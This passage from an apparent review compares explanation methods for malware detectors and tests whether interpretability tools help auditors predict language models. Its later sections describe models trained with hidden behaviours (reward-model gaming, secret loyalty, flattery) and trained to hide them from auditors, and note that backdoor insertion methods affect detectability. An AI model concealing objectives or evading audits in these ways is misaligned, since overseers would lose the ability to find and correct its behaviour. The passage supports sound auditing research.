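In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment. For models with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Among participants warned about possible shortcuts, only the group given TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

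The paper reports that none of the methods was effective without the warning. This seems slightly too harsh, because unwarned participants with TCAV or a heatmap gave normal models a median rating of 4 and shortcut models a median of 3. Still, a neutral rating is unlikely to stop anyone from deploying a faulty model.

#### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In one of their tests, an ideal set of heatmaps scored 1.000 on the measure for a known shortcut, but heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965. On the measure for an unknown shortcut, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996.

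Researchers have proposed replacing the person with a classifier. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on simple images of shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to recognise which models relied on the shortcut, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. An accuracy of 50% would mean the explanations contained no information the classifier could use. Depending on the shortcut, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% of the time with lists of influential training examples.

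The classifier often succeeded even on heatmaps of images without the shortcut. Its accuracy was 59% to 69% when those images came from classes unconnected to the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a good deal of information about shortcuts that people can't perceive.

That is good evidence against the view that the heatmaps are uninformative. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same shortcut, so the shortcut was unknown only in that nobody had described it in words. An auditor with one vendor's model and no examples of the flaw is in a much weaker position. Both studies used images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study of text models in which the best method depended on the task and the shortcut. Researchers have since planted rules in language models to test a wider range of tools.

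### Why the scores disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that many disagreements between faithfulness scores come from the ambiguity noted earlier, that a rationale can mean either that the output depends on its features or that those features are enough to produce it. An attribution is also ambiguous, because its numbers can be read as predicted changes in the model's score or only as a ranking.

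To make the choices explicit, they write each score in the same form:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, each of which gives an altered input $x'$. The assessment rule $\ell$ grades the model's response using only $s(x)$ and $s(x')$. The aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades into one number. Several of the scores above fit this form as follows:

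| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A larger drop is better | Only one comparison |
| AOPC | Inputs with more and more top features replaced | A larger drop is better | Average |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the rationale | A smaller drop is better | Only one comparison |
| PGU | Inputs with noise on lower-ranked features | A smaller absolute change is better | Average |
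| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | A smaller forecasting error is better | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | Pairs each actual drop with the predicted one | Correlation |

Each rewritten score has to rank every pair of explanations the same way the original score does. The form covers only tests of a fixed model, which excludes ROAR and the weight-randomisation checks.

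The argument works well for the model with features A, B and C. "The score depends heavily on A" and "B alone supports most of the score" are both true. Specifying the claim resolves the apparent conflict between them, but more accurate measurement would not have.

It works less well for disagreements about settings. Two versions of PGU with slightly different amounts of noise are different specifications in this form, but their inventors probably meant them to measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues argue that their scores can't be rival measurements of one quantity, because each rewritten version exactly matches its original. But a rough measurement can also be written as an exact formula, so an exact match doesn't rule that out. They allow that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, could be either part of the claim or a detail of measurement. The undocumented settings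 whose influence Tomsett and colleagues found may often be details of measurement.

Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the scores all measure accuracy against the model's behaviour. That is true of the eight scores they rewrite, but partly because the form they use allows only tests that compare the model's outputs. Others, including Jacovi and Goldberg, think a faithful explanation should match the model's internal reasoning, and these tests can't settle that disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, which seems right.

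A specified claim may still not be the one an auditor needs. The paper therefore recommends that people justify each choice by how they will use the explanation, and it works through the reasons US lenders give for refusing a loan.

For the scanner, a security auditor could add each absent feature to a flagged file, one at a time, and use the largest change in score instead of the average. The rationale "macro and script" then fails, because adding the mark changes the score by 1. For the PDF detector with 135 features, this test takes at most 135 extra queries per file. It would still miss an exception that needs two absent features at once.

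## Explanation methods tested on malware and vulnerability detectors

Researchers developed many of the popular attribution methods for images, but explanations of malware detectors must meet different requirements. A person can understand a heatmap of a photograph at a glance, but a program may contain half a million instructions, so an analyst needs an explanation that picks out a few. Attackers also choose some of the detector's inputs, so if an explanation method fails on certain files or takes an hour to process them, attackers can send those files deliberately.

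Warnecke and colleagues turned these demands into six criteria. Their study, published in 2020, compared gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA on four detectors that they rebuilt from earlier work:

- Drebin+ reads an Android app's permissions, hardware requirements, suspicious function calls and network addresses. Its data covers 129,013 apps.
- Mimicus+ is the PDF detector with 135 yes-or-no features. Half of its 10,000 documents are malicious.
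- DAMD reads an Android app's raw instructions, more than half a million for the largest app. It has only 2,123 apps to learn from.
- VulDeePecker looks for security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, in snippets of 50 tokens. Its data has 39,757 snippets.

All four detectors are neural networks with four to six layers, and their accuracy ranges from 91% to 99%. The six explanation methods often gave different explanations for the same detector. On VulDeePecker, each method produced a different list of top ten features.

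### Six criteria and what they measured

The first two criteria apply to explanations in any field, and the other four are specific to security:

- Descriptive accuracy is the score that remains for the predicted class after the tester removes the top $k$ features, or $s(x^{\setminus S_k})$ in the earlier notation. A fast drop is good, so the area under the curve should be small.
- Descriptive sparsity measures how few features an explanation marks as relevant. The tester rescales the attributions to run from −1 to 1 and computes $\text{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(u)\,du$, where $h$ is their normalised histogram. This is the share of features within a distance $r$ of zero, and a large area under its curve is good.
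- Completeness means that the method gives a meaningful explanation for every possible input. It has nothing to do with the property of the same name, that attributions add up to the change in score.
- Stability means that repeated runs on the same input agree. The measure is $|T_i \cap T_j|/k$, where $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the top $k$ features from two runs.
- Efficiency means that computing explanations doesn't hold up an analyst's work.
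- Robustness means that an attacker can't detach the explanation from the prediction by altering the input.

The table gives averages over the four detectors:

| Method | Area under deletion curve (low is better) | Sparsity (high is better) | Stability (high is better) | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
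| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

Integrated gradients and LRP had the best descriptive accuracy, most clearly on DAMD, where removing the instructions they ranked highest cut the area under the accuracy curve to about 0.5. No other method got below 0.858 on that dataset. On VulDeePecker, however, LIME (0.571) did as well as integrated gradients (0.574). These numbers have the usual weaknesses of deletion scores. The comparison also lacks a baseline that removes random features, so it is unclear whether SHAP's 0.823 is better than chance.

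Sparse explanations are easier to check. For one malicious app, LRP gave 14 instructions a relevance above 0.2, few enough for an analyst to check, while LEMNA gave 2,048. But sparsity is only useful if the explanation is also accurate, because a method that always named one meaningless feature would score very well on sparsity.

The completeness results matter most for an audit. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA fit a simple model to altered copies of the input, so some copies must get a different verdict from the original. If the scanner passes a file that has only a macro, it also passes every copy with features removed, and LIME has no difference in verdicts to fit. Warnecke and colleagues found that at least about 5% of the copies must get the opposite verdict for these methods to work properly. By that standard, the three methods could not properly explain 66% of the apps for Drebin+, 45% for DAMD,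 14% of the PDFs and 7% of the code snippets.

Nearly all of these failures occurred on harmless inputs. Few features make an app look malicious and many make it look harmless, so removing features at random easily makes a malicious app look harmless but rarely does the reverse. On Drebin+, 97% of malicious apps had enough copies with the opposite verdict, compared with 24% of benign ones. (The paper's text puts the benign figure several points higher than its table does.) This is a serious problem for anyone investigating missed malware, because the detector classified those files as harmless.

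The three white-box methods give the same result on every run because they involve no random sampling. For the black-box methods, the overlap between runs never reached 0.5, and on DAMD it was between 0.007 and 0.040. This is not very surprising, since LIME and LEMNA used only 500 copies for inputs with up to half a million features. More copies would probably help but take longer, and LEMNA already needed about an hour for the largest app. The times in the table leave out making the copies and running the detector on them, so LIME isn't really faster than integrated gradients.

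All six methods got the lowest rating for robustness, because earlier research had shown that attackers can produce misleading explanations.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP for security work, and LIME for people with only black-box access. They also suggest that people with black-box access could train a neural network to imitate the detector, then apply a white-box method to the imitation. They tested this using LRP on imitations with one, two and three layers. On Drebin+, the imitations shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original, but about 85% with each other. On Mimicus+, they shared about 55% with the original. An auditor who judged the Drebin+ imitations by how well they agreed with each other would therefore overestimate how well they matched the original.

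### Two code snippets

One of the snippets that VulDeePecker classified begins with `c = split(arg[i], "=", &n);`, which splits text at the equals signs. Before the network reads the code, software replaces the names with placeholders, so `i` becomes VAR2 and `n` becomes VAR3. LRP gives both variables positive values, which count towards the prediction, while LIME gives them negative values, which count against it. LEMNA marks nearly everything as relevant.

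The opposite signs may both be correct, because LRP divides up the score of the original snippet, while LIME averages over copies with random tokens blanked out. A token can raise the score in one setting and lower it in the other. But an analyst usually sees only one of these explanations, and the other would lead her to the opposite conclusion. She could blank out VAR2 alone and see whether the score rises or falls, which would at least show the effect of removing that token from this snippet.

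In another snippet, the program uses `memmove` to copy 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. LIME highlights `memmove`. Integrated gradients instead highlights `wmemset`, which only fills the source buffer and which LIME scores as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would find LIME's explanation much more plausible.

However, the network can't be following the programmer's reasoning, because the placeholders hide the numbers 50 and 100, and the 50-token limit cuts off most of the line that creates the smaller buffer. Warnecke and colleagues suggest using descriptive accuracy to choose between such explanations, but on this detector the two methods' average scores differ by only 0.003.

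### Features that have nothing to do with security

The explanations also exposed artefacts, shortcuts that a model learns from its training data without anyone planting them. Drebin+ classified several apps as harmless because they used a touchscreen, appeared in the phone's app launcher and had permission to use the internet, features that are also common in malicious apps. For VulDeePecker, many of the highlighted tokens were semicolons, brackets and equals signs. For Mimicus+, the highlighted features included the number of US-letter-sized boxes in the document.

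Other explanations made sense. Drebin+ relied on the permission to send text messages, which some malware uses to run up charges on premium numbers. For the GoldDream malware family, DAMD relied on instructions in the part of the program that intercepts messages and calls. The paper reports artefacts in all four systems, but its discussion of DAMD describes only sensible patterns.

The PDF detector's strongest signs of malice were two counts of JavaScript elements. JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious documents and 6% of the harmless ones, so an attacker might get past the detector by disguising it. Fonts appeared in 98% of the harmless documents and 21% of the malicious ones, and integrated gradients listed the font count as a reason to pass a file. An attacker could therefore try adding fonts, but would have to query the detector to find out whether that changes the verdict.

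Finding an artefact shows that an explanation method can produce a useful lead. The frequencies confirm that the feature was informative in the data, but not that the model uses it. To show that, the auditor has to change the feature and run the model again.

The PDF feature `pos_page_avg`, the average position of the pages, is among the top reasons for calling a document malicious. Yet it is present in all malicious and benign documents, so it can't have helped the detector separate them. Integrated gradients may have given it a high value because the reference input, a document with every feature at zero, lacks it. If so, the oddity comes from the explanation rather than the detector.

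These discoveries also do not show how many artefacts a method missed, because nobody had a complete list. Analysts notice artefacts that look strange, so they will miss any that look sensible. It is also unclear how much the explanations added, since counting how often each feature occurs in each class would also have revealed the JavaScript.

### What security experts made of the explanations

In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) asked security experts to judge usefulness, which Warnecke and colleagues had judged themselves. The title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of paper that reviews a field and tests its methods. Bhusal and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on three applications: finding anomalies in system logs, detecting malicious PDFs with the same 135 features, and detecting images that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier.

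They measured faithfulness as the correlation between attributions and drops in the model's output. Integrated gradients did best at 0.777. Occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change, scored 0.676, while LIME scored 0.217 and SHAP 0.171. Plain gradients scored lowest, at 0.105, so the results don't quite support their conclusion that gradient-based methods consistently beat methods that alter the input.

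They nevertheless rated occlusion worst overall, because the features it named for malicious PDFs seemed irrelevant. They take its good score as a sign that numerical tests can mislead. That is possible, but a faithful explanation would also look poor if the detector relied on artefacts.

The best method also depended on the task. To detect altered images, Bhusal and colleagues measured how widely the attributions were spread. With plain gradients and a threshold chosen for each dataset, 99% of the images they flagged were altered, and they caught about 94% of the altered ones. Integrated gradients, which scored highest on faithfulness, didn't separate altered from unaltered images well enough to be useful.

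The interviews involved only four experts. The log expert had more than ten years of experience but had never used explanation methods. Several methods gave the highest relevance to a routine message about receiving a block of data. The expert thought it shouldn't have ranked highly, and wanted to know how confident each method was.

The malware expert would use only the methods that ranked a certain image-position feature first, which amounts to choosing methods by how plausible their explanations seem. However, the same expert found one surprising feature from SHAP interesting and asked for real examples of files where it had mattered.

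The two image experts disagreed about whether the heatmaps of normal and altered images looked different. Both criticised the explanations, and one said they needed validation before anyone used them to make decisions. When the researchers showed the experts how the spread of attributions differed, one thought this difference could help build defences but warned that an attacker could adapt to them.

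All four said that current methods don't give meaningful explanations for real tasks. Bhusal and colleagues rated the explanations' actionability (how well they guide a decision) as low for logs and images and low to medium for malware. These are opinions about a few sample explanations. The study didn't measure whether experts made better decisions with them, so it doesn't show whether the explanations help.

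### Whether the 2020 ranking has held

The finding that integrated gradients outperform LIME and SHAP on neural networks has held up fairly well, since Bhusal and colleagues found the same with different tests. The broader claim that white-box methods do better on every criterion has weaker support, because even in the 2020 results LIME had slightly better descriptive accuracy than plain gradients.

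Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, applied the six criteria to network attack detectors. They compared integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLift, which is similar to LRP but uses a reference input. Integrated gradients and LRP mostly did better than DeepLift. DeepLift also took about 20 minutes to explain 10,000 samples on two of the three datasets.

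But on one dataset, removing LRP's top features left the detector's accuracy unchanged or improved it. The detector had been retrained without those features, so other features may have taken their place. This retraining makes the test closer to remove-and-retrain than to the original descriptive accuracy.

The ranking also doesn't cover every kind of detector. Integrated gradients and LRP need a neural network, while many malware detectors are ensembles of decision trees. For those, TreeSHAP avoids the random sampling that made SHAP unstable in the 2020 study. But *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) argues against using SHAP alone.

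Some newer work tests other qualities, such as plausibility, the stated subject of *UntrustVul* (2025). It looks for untrustworthy vulnerability alerts by checking whether the lines of code behind an alert are related to a real vulnerability. This is a sensible way to filter alerts, but the result depends on whether the method that picked out the lines was faithful.

*AsmRAG* (2026) has a language model explain in words why a program is malicious. The researchers split the explanations of 500 malicious programs into single claims to check, such as that a program decrypts text in a certain way. A separate check against source code found that 2.1% of claims were false. The paper calls this kind of test faithfulness, but it measures whether the claims are true of the program, not whether they played any part in the detector's verdict.

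### Global explanations of malware detectors

The 2020 criteria concern explanations of single files. *Evaluating Rule-Based Global XAI Malware Detection Methods* (Li and Gadyatskaya, 2023), a peer-reviewed conference paper, adapted these criteria to methods that extract rules for a whole detector. The study used 3,590 Android apps, half of them malicious, and tested two methods on a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and three on a neural network.

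SIRUS, which extracts rules from a random forest, clearly performed best of the five methods. It produced 55 rules with fewer than three features each. One rule assigns an 87% probability of malware to any app that reads the phone number at least twice or asks for the subscriber's ID. The rules from repeated runs overlapped by 96%, compared with 0% for the other four methods.

That contrast probably overstates the difference. The overlap counts how many rules two runs share, so under the printed formula a small change in one threshold makes a rule count as new. One of the methods that scored 0% produced two rules with more than 100 features each, and two runs are very unlikely to produce identical rules of that length. SIRUS selects rules for stability, which also makes it likely to drop a rule about a rare exception like the scanner's mark, because few of the trees would contain one.

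Li and Gadyatskaya compared the rules' verdicts with the correct labels but not with the forest's verdicts, so they don't report fidelity. It can be estimated from their figures. The forest was right about 98.97% of apps and the SIRUS rules about 92.47%. With only two possible verdicts, the rules and the forest disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If both were tested on the same apps, they disagreed on between

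$$7.53\% - 1.03\% = 6.50\% \quad \text{and} \quad 7.53\% + 1.03\% = 8.56\%$$

of them, which puts the fidelity between 91.4% and 93.5%. Most of the disagreement was of one kind. The precision and recall figures imply that the rules flagged about 15% of harmless apps, while the forest flagged fewer than 1%. Someone who read only the rules would think that the detector was far more suspicious than it is.

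The master's thesis *Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection* (Yu, 2024) extended the comparison to global methods that rank features instead of extracting rules. Partial dependence was the most stable, at 94%. The Morris method, which changes one feature at a time from many starting points, was the most robust, at 95%. Accumulated local effects, a variant of partial dependence for correlated features, was the most effective, at 100%. No method was best on all three measures, so the results don't show which one an analyst should choose.

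For Windows malware, *Rule Extraction and Interaction-Aware Explainability* extracted global rules from a detector trained on EMBER, a public dataset of program files. The rules suggest that the detector often relies on oddities in a file's structure instead of the program's behaviour. This fits the artefacts that local explanations exposed in 2020. But the rules' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 83%, so the detector may also rely on patterns that they don't capture.

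## Do interpretability tools help an auditor predict a language model?

The experts who judged explanations of malware detectors gave their opinions, but nobody measured whether the explanations made them better at their work. An uplift test measures this directly. Two auditors get the same model, the same task and the same information, and only one of them also gets the tool:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{success rate with the tool} - \text{success rate without it}.$$

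The auditor is usually another language model, because researchers can run it thousands of times with identical instructions. The test measures the tool together with the auditor's skill at using it. A tool can extract true information and still not improve the auditor's predictions if the auditor misreads the output or already knew what was in it.

The result also depends on what the auditor without the tool is allowed to do. A tool might help someone who has seen only ten of a model's answers, but not someone who can question the model for an hour.

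### When asking the model would have been enough

An auditor might study a lending model's activations and work out that it penalises part-time workers. If she could have learned this by asking the model, she didn't need the activations. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, and they designed their benchmark, Pando (April 2026), to control for it. They also prove a limit on how much any tool can add.

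Let $D$ be the inputs and outputs the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's own written explanation, and $W$ the tool's output. $X$ is a new input, and $Y$ is the model's yes-or-no answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

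The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$ learns about $Y$ from $W$.

The proof considers an ideal predictor, which always gives the more probable answer. Its accuracy on an input is therefore one half plus the distance between one half and the probability of "yes". The tool can raise accuracy only by changing that probability, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average size of the change for a given amount of information.

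If the model's explanation already contains the whole rule, $I$ is zero and even an ideal auditor gains nothing from a tool. Otherwise, the bound allows a sizeable gain even when $I$ is small. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, about 3% of the information in a fair coin toss, the gain could be up to 10 percentage points.

The bound applies to ideal predictors, which never do worse with more information. Real auditors can predict better with a tool that only presents known facts more clearly, and worse if a tool distracts them.

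### Planted decision trees

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to follow decision trees. Each input describes a car, a film or a request to an AI system in ten named fields, and the model answers yes or no. Each tree uses one to four of the fields. With a one-field tree, for example, a model might recommend a car if it is used and reject it otherwise. The researchers kept only models that gave the tree's answer on more than 95% of validation inputs.

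They also trained a third of the models to give the true reason after each answer, and a third to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields. The remaining third were not trained to explain their answers.

The auditor saw a model's answers to ten random inputs, in most conditions along with one extra source of information about the same ten. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The table shows how often the prediction matched the model's answer:

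| Extra information | No explanation learned | Faithful explanation learned | Misleading explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's written explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

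When the models explained themselves faithfully, reading their explanations helped the auditor more than any tool did. When the explanations were unfaithful, the two gradient-based methods improved the auditor's predictions by about 3 to 5 points. The other three tools never improved them by more than half a point, and circuit tracing sometimes made them about two points worse.

The averages have a margin of error of about two points, so the gain from plain gradients is not much larger than the error, although it appears in all three columns. The gain from relevance patching is more certain, and it rose to about 10 points when the auditor had only three examples and the model gave no explanation or a misleading one.

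Every auditor did poorly on hard rules, scoring between 57% and 61% when the trees used four fields and no explanation was given. The auditor using relevance patching still identified the relevant fields much better than the auditor without a tool, with an F1 score of 57% against 34%. This hardly improved its predictions, because knowing that a price matters doesn't give the price at which the answer changes.

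The auditor without a tool seems to have been a fairly weak baseline. One comparison method was a simple program that generated 200,000 random trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and let them vote on each new input. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. For models with misleading explanations, it did about as well as relevance patching, even though it used nothing from inside the model. The program had an advantage because it considered only trees, and the rule was a tree. Still, some of the improvement from a tool could disappear if the auditor made better use of the examples she already had.

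Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor. It tested 78 versions and discarded more than 45 attempts, including some based on sparse autoencoders, attention weights and hidden states. Its best version beat relevance patching by only one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

### What the tools were reading

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues took 80 of the car models and converted each tool's output into a score for each of the five fields with two possible values. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the field, its value, and whether the model's rule used the field.

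| Tool | Which field | Extra from its value | Extra from whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 2% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active features | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

Nearly half the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored, regardless of the model's rule. The sparse autoencoder had a similar problem. It might report a feature for the BMW brand because the input mentions a BMW, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the brand affected the answer. Gradients measure how the answer responds to each field, which is much closer to what the auditor wanted to know.

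Part of the failure may come from the labels, because a sparse autoencoder feature counted towards a field only if its written label mentioned that field. The analysis also doesn't cover circuit tracing, for which auditors received traces cut down to about 200,000 tokens. That may still have been too much to use.

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such a favourable setting, where the fields have names and the rules are short, are unlikely to succeed in real audits. But the setting is less favourable to the sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which came ready-made, with features fitted to ordinary text instead of the planted rules. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning, which might have kept the fine-tuned copies closer to the original model, didn't help. The study also didn't test whether the ranking of tools holds for larger models, which may compute a rule quite differently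 from a lightly fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model.

The auditor also couldn't choose the ten inputs. Choosing them would have let her change one field at a time and see how the answer changed, which would probably have been more useful than most of the tools.

For security audits, the benchmark's more serious limit is that it contains no rare exceptions. Its trees split the inputs roughly in half at each step, and a field counts as relevant only if changing it at random alters the model's output more than 1% of the time. The scanner's mark would count as irrelevant, because changing it at random alters the output for about 0.05% of files. An auditor who overlooked the mark would still predict the scanner correctly 99.975% of the time, so a tool that revealed it would barely improve the auditor's accuracy.

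### Searching for a hidden behaviour

An auditor of a new language model often doesn't know what to look for. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exercise of this kind by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward model, which grades answers automatically during training. Teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. They succeeded by looking at which sparse autoencoder features were active, though this was only one of several techniques in the exercise.

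This showed that people can find a planted objective with such tools. It is weaker evidence that the tools improve an auditor's performance, because people used several techniques on a single model and we can't tell how much each one contributed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran the test on a larger scale. They trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all, by combining two choices:

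- How the model learned the behaviour: from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or from 40,000 documents that described it.
- How the model learned not to confess: by imitating evasive replies, or by a method that also penalised confessions, which worked better.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. It repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. Allowing ten guesses is lenient, since a real auditor would have to work out which one was right.

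With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. Some behaviours were visible in normal conversation, so it needed no special tool for them. The best three tools also worked by prompting:

- Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue a piece of raw text (58.0%).
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%).
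- Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words (51.6%).

These figures are for versions in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat, so most of the improvement came from trying a wider range of prompts.

Tools that use the model's internals helped less. On models trained on documents and given the weaker protection against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, well below the rate with chat alone.

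Sheshadri and colleagues also found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but didn't help the auditor. The auditor sometimes used the tool too little, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might narrow this gap.

Zhong and colleagues object that AuditBench controls neither what the models' answers reveal about them nor how many questions the auditor asks, so it can't isolate the benefit of examining the models' internals. This is a fair criticism of AuditBench as a test of interpretability. It matters less to an auditor who only wants to find the behaviour, because finding it through prompting is as useful as finding it from activations. However, all three of the best techniques need control over the raw text that the model receives, which an ordinary chat window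 doesn't provide.

#### How the behaviour got there

The results depended heavily on the training method. The best prompting tool found 87% of behaviours learned from documents under the weaker protection and 83% under the stronger. Its gains on behaviours learned from demonstrations were modest, and largely disappeared under the stronger protection. Perhaps a model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour can more easily repeat them.

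AuditBench didn't fully control for how strongly each model showed its behaviour, and stronger behaviours may be easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues dealt with this by planting the same behaviour in several ways and adjusting the training until the models showed it about equally often. They used much smaller models, with about a billion parameters, and three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion.

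How easily the tools found a behaviour still varied greatly with the training method. The researchers tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant called the Jacobian lens. No ranking of training methods held across behaviours, tools and models, with two partial exceptions. Behaviours were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data instead of adding them at the end. They were generally much harder to find in "student" models that had learned them by imitating another model's output.

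Success in auditing a model with a planted behaviour depends partly on how the researchers planted it. This is worrying for security audits, because an attacker can choose the insertion method that makes a backdoor hardest to detect.

### Behaviours nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on naturally occurring behaviours. Their pipeline, CHIVE (August 2026), gives a language model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviours, and an agent then edits the prompt to find out what changes them.

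In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers returned by a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 explanations. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The rest of the program made no difference. The parameter names apparently misled the model, even though it often traced the arithmetic correctly before giving the wrong range.

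Every edit has a measured result, so it can serve as a test question. The predictor sees the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues kept only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or at most 15. The agent had thought the edits with little effect were worth testing, so they weren't obviously ineffective.

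The experiment compared a predictor that read only the conversation with one that could also make up to five calls to a tool. The table shows the results for 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B. Each number is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
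|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse at predicting. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool didn't help either. The questions were hard enough to leave room for improvement. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the tools still didn't help on the questions where the predictor had been unsure from the conversation alone.

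#### Helpful and misleading outputs

The tools changed the predictions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In one case where a tool helped, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The edit added a reminder that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly became more confident that the reminder would change nothing.

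In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The predictor therefore concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

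The second error was typical. With the autoencoder, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

The descriptions almost never stated a cause, but they often included weaker hints. Another language model found a supporting hint for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't, so someone who had read only the hints could predict which edits mattered better than by guessing. But adding the hints to a prediction based on the conversation improved the score by only 0.001, because the conversation already contained nearly all the same information.

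### Training a model to predict itself

The same experiments can also provide training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a certain edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the measured answer. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B, which has about 50 times as many parameters.

Both models improved substantially on new conversations, including simulated ones that were designed to provoke bad behaviour and were unlike the training data. They scored about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. The trained models did slightly better than Opus when the researchers included vaguer behaviours they had originally filtered out.

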